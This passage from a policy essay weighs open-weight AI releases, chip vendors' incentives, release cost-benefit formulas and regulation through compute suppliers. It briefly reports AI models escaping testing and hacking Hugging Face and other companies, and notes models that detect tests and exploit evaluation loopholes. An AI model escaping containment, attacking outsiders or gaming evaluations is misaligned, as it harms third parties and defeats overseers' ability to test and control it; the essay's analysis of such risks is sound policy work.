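Nvidia published its July 27 statement to launch the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies and foundations that promise to develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. The founders included Microsoft, IBM, Dell, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, according to w.media's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). By August 4 the alliance had more than 120 members. Nvidia has added later arrivals, such as Amazon, which joined on August 4, to its list of "inaugural partners", so the list no longer shows who the original members were.

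| Company | On the letter's August list | On the Alliance's list |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Yes |
| AMD, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei | No | No |

The members say they will use open technologies to fix and disclose vulnerabilities. They want policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". They accept that people can misuse open models, and they call for strong safeguards, rules against malicious use and rigorous evaluation. Their statement sets no common test for a model before release and no level of ability at which members would withhold weights.

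Nvidia's first contribution was NOOA, an open-source harness meant to make agents easier to test and audit. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes the output as of August 4. The most important item was probably the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft set of guidelines on which the Linux Foundation invited comments. Under the proposal, participants would confidentially collect reports of AI incidents and near misses, inform the people affected, look for recurring failures and publish recommendations. If companies report their incidents, SAFE could help show how often guardrails obstruct defenders and how often attackers use open models, neither of which can be determined from the Hugging Face case alone.

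Members also offered tools and models. Mistral released the weights of Shieldstral, a model that screens text and images for unsafe material, and Cisco released two small models that locate known vulnerabilities in code. Some of the other tools are older than the Alliance. Microsoft first released PyRIT, its software for testing AI systems by attacking them, in 2024.

The best example of adaptation comes from CrowdStrike, which fine-tuned Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano model to turn plain-language questions into searches of security logs and reported 96% accuracy in internal tests. It also published research in which a specialized Nemotron Nano model beat much larger models at sorting security alerts. Small models pose less risk than the most capable ones, so these results are a stronger argument for releasing small models than large ones.

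Companies can also share security tools without agreeing about open weights. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) reported that Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all members of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group for making AI applications more secure, at its launch in July 2024.

### Many suppliers or a few

The letter's signers warn that reliance on a few closed models gives a few companies control of critical technology. If one provider suffers a breach, raises its prices or withdraws a model, all its customers are affected at once. Customers had lost access to a model the month before, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for part of June. Willison thought the episode made the signers' fear of restrictions reasonable. Customers running an open-weight model on their own machines could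 have kept using it through a similar order, which would be a problem if the government had good reason to withdraw the model.

Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that closed-model companies could use safety rules to entrench themselves, because the rules would make it harder for smaller competitors to release models. Amodei responds by proposing mandatory tests for only the most capable models, with exemptions for startups and universities. That would protect most small developers, but not a company such as Moonshot that publishes models close to the frontier.

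Open weights still leave some single points of failure. Thousands of products may depend on one popular open model and share its flaws. Concentration can also move to another part of the supply chain. A customer can choose among dozens of open models but still run them all on Nvidia's accelerators, and may download them from a site that Nvidia is buying. The signers say that open weights also create competition among chip and cloud companies. They might, because a customer who has the weights can move them to another supplier's machines if the software works well there.

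### Private data and foreign models

Running a model privately protects a company's records, and the company can keep whatever improvements it makes. The signers extend this argument to "American sovereignty". Other countries can make the same case, though a government that runs an open model on imported accelerators still depends on a foreign supplier for the next generation of chips. Many users will have to rent hardware to run a large model, so their data will go to a cloud provider instead of the developer. In either case, the gain is mainly in privacy and independence, and it does little to stop other people from misusing the model.

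The letter makes the point about foreign models only briefly, warning that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". A July 22 letter from the Little Tech Association, which represents smaller technology companies, was more direct. Its 179 signers said that American startups already depended on Chinese open-weight models and that losing them would act as an "intelligence tax", according to the Chinese site Huxiu in *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026).

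Huxiu cites several figures for this dependence. Nearly half the startups surveyed ran products on Chinese open models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that 80% of the open-source AI startups that pitched to the firm built on them. On OpenRouter, Chinese models accounted for more than 30% of American companies' use every week since early February, peaking at 46%. These figures describe startups and the customers of one service, so the share across all American businesses could be much lower.

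The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, judged in November 2025 that the United States and China each had about 20 laboratories releasing high-quality models, but that many of the American ones offered smaller models under more restrictive licences. This gave foreign developers an advantage. A rule that bound only American developers would probably increase it, and people who wanted a dangerous model could still download a foreign one.

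This is a strong objection to restricting only American releases, but a weaker one to rules based on what a model can do, wherever it comes from. The Little Tech signers themselves preferred safeguards tied to a model's capability, its users and its setting. Anthropic's proposal would also cover foreign models, but Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's agreement. Without that agreement, an American test could delay or stop an American release while a similar Chinese model stayed available.

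### Supporters who sell no chips

Many supporters of open weights do not sell accelerators. The letter's signers include Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, whose researchers published open-weight models before Nvidia released its first Nemotron. The Linux Foundation, which coordinates large open-source projects, signed the letter and joined the Alliance. The foundation said in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that the Alliance would give defenders more visibility and control.

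Some academic researchers, such as Casper and colleagues, also value openness but doubt that safeguards on open weights can last.

Some of these supporters still depend on companies with a stake in the outcome. Hardware and cloud companies pay membership fees to the Linux Foundation, Mozilla earns much of its income from Google, and EleutherAI trained its early models on accelerators from Google and CoreWeave. Hugging Face was independent when it signed the letter but agreed to sell itself to Nvidia less than two months later. But open-source developers argued for public inspection and private use long before chip companies spent heavily on models, so commercial interest cannot be the only reason people hold these views.

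## The critics' case that chip sellers bear too little of the risk

A company that sells accelerators gains from almost any use of a model, including harmful ones, because every use requires computing power. If someone uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm. Economists call harm that a decision imposes on others an externality, and pollution is the usual example. Critics argue that hardware vendors will therefore release models too readily and test them too little.

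Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was open about the gain in a July 2026 interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), saying, "Free AI should be great for hardware." Investors were less sure, and Nvidia's shares had just fallen on fears that cheap, efficient models such as Kimi K3 would reduce the need for chips.

### The release decision as a formula

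A firm that considers only its own finances releases a model when

B − C − aH > 0

B is the firm's expected gain. For a hardware vendor, that includes extra accelerator sales. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) argues that it also includes less dependence on a few large customers that could design their own chips. C is the cost of the release, including testing, support and any sales that the free model takes from paid products. H is the expected harm, which is the cost of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The share of H that the firm bears is a. For society as a whole, a is 1 because all of the harm falls on someone.

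*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a developer's incentives in nearly the same way, as profit minus the developer's share of the harm. Commey concludes that a firm may release more than is good for society when a free model draws customers to its other products or undercuts a competitor, while the misuse harms strangers.

In an invented example, a vendor expects a free model to bring in $500 million of extra profit and to cost $100 million to test, publish and support. The model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $200 billion, so the expected harm, H, is $2 billion. The vendor expects to pay for 5% of any harm.

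| | Vendor (a = 5%) | Society (a = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (B) | $500 million | $500 million |
| Cost (C) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Harm counted (aH) | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Result | $300 million gain | $1.6 billion loss |

The vendor releases the model even though the expected harm is five times its profit. It would hold the model back only if its share of that harm, a, were above 20%, or (B − C)/H.

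The same gap discourages testing. Suppose spending another $80 million on tests and repairs would halve the chance of a disaster. That would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the vendor only $50 million, so the vendor would skip the work.

The formula leaves out benefits to everyone else, such as cheaper software and better defences. If those came to more than $1.6 billion, the release in the example would be good for society. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to one such benefit. Most countries cannot train or host the most capable models, so restrictions on open weights would leave them more dependent on foreign providers. A vendor collects only part of benefits like these, so in some cases it may release too little.

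The result also depends on a guess about how likely a disaster is. If the chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, H would be $200 million and society would be $200 million better off. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions with such high stakes and so much uncertainty. Climate planners use an alternative, testing each option against many possible futures, but nobody has shown that it works well for advanced AI. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding a vendor's incentives than for deciding whether a particular model should be released.

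### What would raise the vendor's share

Legal liability is the most direct way to raise a. If courts made the vendor in the example pay for 30% of the harm, it would expect to lose $200 million by releasing the model. Liability works best against rich companies. A startup with $1 billion in assets could cover at most 0.5% of a $200 billion disaster. Nvidia takes in more than $100 billion every quarter, so liability might restrain it more than a small developer with an equally dangerous model. But victims would have to prove that a particular model contributed to the harm, which would be hard if a stranger had modified it and run it privately.

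Liability rules can also make someone other than the developer pay for harm. The White House reportedly considered making American companies that use Chinese models accept liability for breaches (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*). That would make users more careful, but the developers and their chip suppliers would not directly pay for the harm.

A company can owe penalties for poor testing even if no harm follows. Axios reported that Anthropic had endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months. The state attorney general could have sought civil penalties from companies that did not comply. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions.

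Insurance makes a company pay for a possible future loss before release. If the law required the vendor in the example to insure a quarter of the harm, a fair premium would be $500 million, enough to make the release unprofitable. An insurer might charge less if the vendor tested more. Voluntary insurance would do much less, since a company has little reason to insure against losses that other people will bear. Insurers would also struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened, and would probably cap payouts.

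Concern for its reputation can raise the vendor's share of the loss, a, without any change in the law. If the disaster would cost the vendor $50 billion in later profits, its share would rise to 25%, and it would withhold the model. This effect depends on customers learning whose model was involved and having another supplier. A company that dominates the market for accelerators may lose fewer customers after a scandal than a developer whose users can switch models in an afternoon.

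### Dangers that appear after release

An estimate of a model's harm can include only the dangers that someone has thought of. If users discover six months after release that an open-weight model can help design a pathogen, nobody can recall it, so it could keep causing harm that the original estimate left out.

Commey represents this with a separate one-time cost for irreversible releases. The values, assumed for illustration on an arbitrary scale, are 0.38 for open weights with safeguards, 0.52 for open weights with few restrictions and zero for controlled access. A vendor that ignores this cost will treat open and closed releases as equally risky whenever they look equally safe at launch.

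More testing before release would help but cannot find every problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that the most capable models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The number of people who can run a model also tends to grow over time. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, which puts it out of reach of most individuals and small organizations for now. Hardware vendors are working on compressed versions and better chips, which will lower that barrier.

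Fine-tuning adds to the problem because users can remove the guardrails that made a model look safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) concluded that safeguards are easier to remove from open models than from closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes later evidence of this risk. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how well the model would withstand tampering. On questions about practical biology that could matter for weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Such questions measure knowledge, and a high score does not prove that a novice could carry out the work. Other open-weight models available at the time scored about as well.

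A developer that bears little of the harm also has little reason to invent stronger protections. Casper and colleagues say that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for the most capable open-weight models. They call the necessary research a collective good, meaning that everyone would benefit but no single company could collect the full value.

Guardrails that an expert can remove may still be worth having. Commey's model assumes that skilled attackers remove them but many casual users don't bother, so they do more good than harm if the misuse they deter outweighs the legitimate work they obstruct. Better methods may also come. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic described its research with AE Studio on training models in separable parts as a promising way to make open weights safer.

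### One supplier's example

Nvidia sells chips to most of the large AI developers, owns shares in several and publishes training recipes for others to copy. If it released capable models after light testing, a smaller developer could cite Nvidia as evidence that light testing is normal. A customer that relied on Nvidia for scarce accelerators might also hesitate to criticize it. A careless release by Nvidia could therefore lead to careless releases by others, and Nvidia's estimate of H would probably leave out the harm from those.

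This argument is harder to test than the others because developers have their own reasons to neglect safety. DeepSeek, which does not sell chips, released its V3.2 model with a document that did not mention safety testing, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The company may have run tests and kept the results private. An influential supplier could also raise standards, for instance by publishing thorough tests and expecting the same of the developers it funds.

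### Who makes the case

Few critics make the whole argument. Commey comes closest, in a wider analysis that also criticizes closed developers. Other researchers focus on the loss of control over models after release. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that open weights speed up safety research and help share power, but that nobody can stop bad actors from using a dangerous model once it is public.

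Some policy writers criticise chip sales. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* argues that Chinese developers have weaker safety practices than American ones and tend to publish their weights, which could spread dangerous abilities to terrorists and other groups outside any government's control. It says Kimi was almost certainly trained on Nvidia chips that were smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand, and it favours tighter export controls. On this view, a vendor can contribute to proliferation without releasing a model. Another Transformer article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, proposes matching the checks before an open release to the model's abilities.

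At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of raising the company's profits for years at the expense of the country's security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her accusation was about chip exports to China, so it does not show that Nvidia has been careless with its open models.

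### What closed developers stand to gain

Closed-model developers have the most obvious commercial reason to support restrictions. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, compared with $15 for Kimi K3 and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and Axios noted that cheap open models could reduce their profit margins just as they did.

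The formula can also describe the incentives of developers who keep their models closed. Keeping a model closed protects subscription income and gives the developer usage data. The developer does not bear the harm when this prevents outsiders from doing research or defenders from stopping attacks. Commey finds that such a company may want more restriction than is good for society, even when restriction does not improve security.

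Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, and conceded that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition". Techdirt (2026) still suspected self-interest. It questioned why a crackdown on distillation, which helps competitors build cheaper models, was also needed if mandatory tests would catch dangerous ones. Like David Sacks, it also objected that mandatory tests could favour the largest companies.

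The point about distillation is only partly fair. Amodei opposes distillation mainly because it helps authoritarian governments catch up with the United States, which safety tests would not prevent. But a crackdown on it would also protect Anthropic's prices. His testing proposal is harder to dismiss as self-serving because it would also cover Anthropic's own models. Huang argues that closed developers have little to fear because people who first try AI through a free model may later pay for a better one.

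Closed developers also impose risks on people who never agreed to bear them. OpenAI did so when its models broke into Hugging Face. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped testing and hacked companies. Neither company needed to publish weights to harm outsiders. These incidents weaken any claim that chip sellers are uniquely reckless, but they don't change the sellers' incentives.

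### Customers and the threat of chip rules

Vendors can reply that their customers make them careful. NVIDIA's *What are the benefits and downsides of open models* (2026) recommends open models to companies that want control over their data, predictable costs and the ability to inspect what they run. Banks, hospitals and government agencies will not buy systems that leak records or give staff dangerous advice.

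Customers worry mostly about harm to themselves. A bank cares whether a model leaks its customers' data, but it has much less reason to care whether a stranger can fine-tune the same model to write malware. Customer pressure may therefore lead a vendor to test thoroughly for reliability and privacy while neglecting the risk that the model helps someone make biological weapons. Government buyers are a partial exception, because they may have to respond to an attack on the public.

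The threat of regulation is probably a stronger restraint. Data centers bring in nearly all of Nvidia's revenue, so new limits on chip sales could cost it far more than any free model earns. Three bills to restrict chip exports to China were reportedly about to enter the Senate's annual defense bill in the week that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 (Transformer, *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*). At the December hearing, Warren urged Congress to tighten the controls (YubaNet, *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing*, 2026). Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

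A vendor that fears chip rules, however, can make its models safer or lobby against the rules. Careful testing of its own models offers limited protection, because a disaster involving another company's model could bring the same restrictions. That could give Nvidia a reason to promote better safety practices across the industry, if it thought the restrictions likely enough.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

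Perhaps the best reply is that H is often small. The relevant figure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. Huang relied on this idea when he urged wider access to Anthropic's restricted cyber model, Claude Mythos, saying "open models are available anyhow". If a new Nemotron model is no better at dangerous tasks than the Chinese models whose outputs helped train it, withholding it would prevent little harm.

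The marginal risk of a release depends on who uses the model. Commey estimates what a release adds for each group after t years as q × e^(−λt), where q is the model's usefulness to that group and λ is the rate at which its members find substitutes. With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, an attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after one year, and a defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, release helps defenders more. But if attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much for attackers after one year. Casual criminals may have almost no other way to get such a model, so they gain nearly its full value in both cases.

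Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for selected defenders, then open release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. With a wider range, controlled access came out best almost as often as open weights with safeguards. Controlled access also did much better when casual misuse was common. The exercise offers little support for either a general ban or release with few restrictions, but it cannot identify the right policy for a real model until someone measures how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes.

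The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Clark (2026) also reported the shrinking gap in *Import AI 465*. Vendors can cite this gap to argue that an open release adds little to what closed models already offer. But for an attacker, a closed model is a poor substitute for an open one if its developer monitors use and closes suspicious accounts. The open release may be the first time that anyone can use the ability unobserved.

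Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If ten developers each publish a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the ten releases together have made a serious attack much easier. A vendor that publishes models, data and training recipes helps raise the baseline it will use to judge its next release.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing alternatives. It recommends outside audits and the most intensive testing for open releases that surpass the best closed models, common tests for those that match them, and simpler checks for those well behind. Most small models, including those vendors make for laptops and cars, would need only the simpler checks, and the cost of testing would fall on the few releases for which the critics'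 argument is strongest.

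## The case for governing models through their suppliers, and the case against

Regulators can enforce a rule requiring tests before a model's release by dealing with developers directly, but many developers publish models. Only a few companies make the most advanced accelerators or rent them out in large numbers, so some researchers want governments to regulate AI partly through those suppliers.

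### Why chips are easier to regulate than models

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early version of this argument. It claims that computing has four properties that suit it to regulation. Its 19 authors included several OpenAI employees and Yoshua Bengio.

Large-scale computing is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators in a building that draws a great deal of power. By one estimate, only about 140 data centers of the relevant size existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can also refuse to let others use it, and two people can't use the same capacity at once. Access to a published file is harder to restrict because anyone can copy it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

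Regulators can also quantify computing by counting chips and measuring their speed, memory and connections, so a law can set a numerical threshold. Finally, only a few companies control the supply. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data center GPUs.

Sastry and colleagues rated computing against the other ingredients of AI and against the finished model.

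| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings for a trained model apply only while the developer keeps the weights private. Once the weights are published, it is hard to keep anyone from using the model, and its supply is no longer concentrated. This is one reason given for overseeing development as well as use. Another is that thieves can steal weights the developer never meant to publish.

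*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) extends the argument to treaties. If governments could locate nearly all AI chips and confirm that the chips were being used harmlessly, they could be confident that nobody was secretly developing dangerous AI. The paper acknowledges that developers might one day use other kinds of hardware, which would weaken this approach.

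In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI shift attention from training to use. They point out that a finished model often performs better when it gets more computing time for each task. Cloud providers might therefore be able to spot misuse long after a model's release.

### Four duties for suppliers

Reporting is the least demanding duty proposed for suppliers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals, credits Sastry and colleagues with the idea that chip makers and sellers should report chip transfers. It credits Lennart Heim and others with the idea that cloud providers should report how much computing each developer uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes a worldwide registry of chip production and sales, with surprise audits, modelled on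 nuclear safeguards.

A report on a large training run could alert a regulator while the developer still controls the weights, when a warning about an open-weight model is most useful. The value of such reports depends heavily on the compute threshold that triggers them. The European Union's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Nemotron 3 Super took roughly a fifth of that, so a reporting duty with the same threshold would not have covered it.

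With customer checks, suppliers would know who is using their computing power. Janet Egan and Heim proposed such checks for US cloud providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), borrowing from the rules banks follow. Providers would report information about a company, its staff and its intended uses. Egan and Heim noted that Microsoft had already suggested something similar.

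Microsoft renewed the proposal on December 8, 2026. Its president, Brad Smith, asked Congress to require cloud providers to know which customers use AI models, according to Constantin's *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026). Providers would also have to report suspicious behaviour, and Smith presented the checks as extra protection against misuse of open-weight models, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* adds that the checks would be stricter for riskier uses, continue after a customer gained access and cover intermediaries. If intermediaries were not covered, a banned customer could rent from a reseller.

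The same plan would have the government test the most capable models before release. Constantin reports that Microsoft wants open-weight models left out of this testing, but KBY Technologies describes an exemption only for open-weight models below the frontier. If all open-weight models were exempt, a developer could release one without a government test even if it matched the best closed models, and the plan would rely much more on customer checks.

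Suppliers could also refuse to sell to a developer, or to host its models, until it had run safety tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a similar approach, enforcing limits through licences, supply contracts and cloud platforms. Sastry and colleagues discuss the related idea of requiring several parties to approve a risky training run.

A duty to require testing is awkward for chip sellers because a developer usually buys accelerators before the model exists. A seller could ask only for a promise to test, or for evidence that the developer tested its earlier models. A hosting site is better placed because it receives the finished weights and could demand test results before listing them. Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Liability might persuade hosts to ask for tests, but they might find it cheaper to drop the models.

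The remaining duty is to stop serving known abusers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes how cloud providers could enforce rules by restricting access. Some opponents of other controls are sympathetic to this approach. For example, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the United States should abandon export controls that don't work, but that the companies that provide access to models are often best placed to act.

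A supplier can cut off an abuser only if it notices the abuse. Goemans and colleagues describe three sources of evidence that a cloud provider might combine: the customer's identity, signs of dangerous content and unusual surges in computing. A surge from a verified drug company might need no follow-up, while the same surge from an unknown customer, together with a warning from a content filter, could justify checking selected logs. Abuse is much harder to detect when a customer rents bare machines and runs its own copy of an open-weight model. The provider may be unable to see the content without new privacy technology, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the required scale would be legally or commercially workable.

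### Conditions on grants, chips and membership

Companies that pay for open-weight models could set conditions too. A hardware vendor could offer grants, free accelerators or a place in a group like the Nemotron Coalition only to developers who test for dangerous abilities before they publish weights. The agreement would need to specify the tests, who runs them and which results would stop the release. The tests should also cover a version of the model fine-tuned to remove its refusals.

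Funding a developer in stages would give a hardware vendor some leverage. Suppose the vendor promises 1,000 accelerators, half at the start and half once an outside tester has reported. A developer that skips the tests loses the second 500. If all 1,000 arrive at the start, the vendor may have nothing left to withhold except future support.

It is unclear whether any company that funds open models already requires such tests. Biology offers a close precedent. Goemans and colleagues note that the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to order synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen their orders. A government could likewise make testing a condition of funding for models. The National Science Foundation, for example, could require it in projects like the one it funds at Ai2 with Nvidia, even if the vendor didn't ask for it.

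Nvidia already attaches commercial conditions to its support, such as near-exclusive use of its hardware at the Ohio data centers. Adding a testing requirement to a contract would be no harder.

The main weakness of making safety tests a condition of vendor funding is that developers can decline the money. Nvidia's grant matters a great deal to a nonprofit like Ai2, but a startup that can raise billions has other options. Careful developers would probably accept the condition and careless ones would seek funding elsewhere, so the tests might mostly cover models that were already fairly safe. The vendor would also be judging releases that it hopes will sell chips. An outside tester that reports to the public or a regulator would reduce this conflict of interest, and would keep a vendor with its own models from privately examining a competitor's.

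### Efficiency gains and copied weights

Developers keep learning to do more with less computing power, so any threshold goes out of date. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that advances in algorithms have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Sastry and colleagues list such advances among the limits of their own approach, along with specialized models that are dangerous but need little computing power.

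Training thresholds also miss improvements made after training. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by doing more computation on each problem. That computation has to run on someone's chips, so some of the demand for computing power moves from training to use. But an individual attacker may not need enough computing power to stand out among a cloud provider's ordinary customers.

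Supporters reply that efficiency doesn't remove the need for large data centers at the frontier. The analyst Martijn Rasser told The Cipher Brief that training the next generation of models takes both better algorithms and enormous computing power. Shortages of computing power do seem to hurt developers. Asia Society reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their previous daily level because demand overwhelmed its servers. But the shortage didn't stop Zhipu from publishing the weights of the model, GLM 4.7, which people with chips elsewhere could run.

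Sastry and colleagues concede that computing power is a less effective means of control once weights are available, because a single user needs far less hardware than a developer and can reduce that need further by compressing the model. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls still work only at the right chokepoints.

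### Privacy, small developers and private power

Customer checks require companies to collect sensitive information, and monitoring customers' activity is even more intrusive. Goemans and colleagues cite an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that checks by cloud providers would conflict with other rules, including privacy law.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, makes a broader case against monitoring built into chips in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball accepts that such monitoring could, in principle, catch misuse of open-weight models and free their developers from a task they cannot perform, but argues that it would put a government-mandated security hole in every AI chip. Ball points to the Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks partly through a system the law required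 for police wiretaps, and adds that people might move their AI work to unmonitored hardware. Ball supports a narrower bargain, in which the government speeds up permits for data centers that meet strict cybersecurity standards.

Checking everyone who downloads a model would be different from checking companies that rent thousands of accelerators. Just Security warns that requiring open-model developers to identify their users would destroy the core of open access and do little about domestic misuse. Sastry and colleagues try to avoid such problems by exempting small-scale computing.

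Legal duties on suppliers could still hurt the smaller ones. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, sees the company's plan as closer to a way of keeping smaller rivals out. Microsoft says it already runs risk-based checks on Foundry, its service for building with AI models, so a legal duty would probably cost it less than it would cost a new cloud company starting from nothing. Microsoft's proposal that large providers share their tools with smaller ones would narrow that gap, but it might also make the smaller ones dependent on a competitor's judgment about who looks suspicious.

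Suppliers that decide who may use AI can also make mistakes. A cloud provider scanning for attack code could cut off a victim during an emergency, just as closed models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators. A supplier may not offer the reasons and right of appeal that usually come with a court order. Sastry and colleagues call for procedural safeguards on any control, which could include notice, an explanation and a quick independent review.

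Suppliers can also use their position for commercial ends. Smaller cloud companies that want accelerators from Nvidia must now tell it who their customers are and how much computing each one needs, according to a report in The Information relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Such lists could help enforce export rules, but they could also show Nvidia which developers are growing and which are trying other companies' chips. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that a cloud provider's powers to keep records, verify claims and enforce rules can serve private control or shared stewardship, depending on who governs them.

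Weak customer checks have drawbacks too. When the US government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, Khawam writes, so it disabled the models for everyone. Better checks would have let Americans keep their access, but they would also have made it easier to exclude people by nationality, which many customers would consider a harm in itself.

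### Foreign suppliers

If American companies refuse a customer, another supplier may serve it. Brookings notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba built strong open models despite US export controls, and that Zhipu developed one with Huawei's Ascend chips. Ball expects each new restriction to give other countries more reason to build a complete alternative to American hardware. Once they have one, the United States loses this form of control. Tech Policy Press adds that broad restrictions may push activity into other jurisdictions and leave regulators knowing less about where models are going.

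This objection is strongest against controls imposed by one country. Its strength also depends on how good the alternatives are and how soon they arrive, because even a delay of a year or two would give defenders time to prepare. The US government still sees something to gain from controls. In November 2026, it issued a rule against Chinese companies' use of restricted chips through foreign data centers (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*).

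### What each side needs to be true

Regulation through suppliers works only if a company can control some stage of the supply chain and is willing to use that control. To have control, the company must be able to tell dangerous developers or users from everyone else, and they must have no easy way around it. It must also have a reason to refuse them, whether that is the law, its reputation or its own convictions. Nvidia's demand for customer lists suggests that a vendor can learn a lot about its indirect customers when scarce chips and export rules give it a reason to, but it is much weaker evidence that the vendor would turn away a paying customer for skipping safety tests.

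Critics need only one of the conditions to fail, but their objections don't all apply to the same situation. Suppliers can't censor the use of a model that people can run without any supplier's help. If suppliers can silence a developer by withholding computing, computing is still a working control point, and the dispute is about who should be trusted with it.

Each side may be right about different models. A company that needs tens of thousands of accelerators for a training run has few places to get them, while the owner of a gaming PC can run a compressed Nemotron model without anyone's permission. Kimi K3 is in between, because anyone can download it but most people would have to rent the accelerators it needs.

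## Whether chip and cloud sales explain the releases

A supplier that earns money whenever people run open-weight models has a reason not to restrict them. How strong that reason is depends on whether the models increase its sales and on what else it sells. Nvidia has been fairly direct about the connection. Before the launch of Nemotron 3 in December 2025, Kari Briski, a vice president for AI software, said that offering the best development platform would lead people to "choose our platform, choose our GPU", according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Wants To Be Your Open Source Model Provider*.

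Chip sales explain much of why Nvidia and Huawei release open-weight models. They explain less about the releases from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which also make money from closed models. They cannot explain why Mistral and DeepSeek publish weights, since neither sells chips.

### How a free model can sell chips

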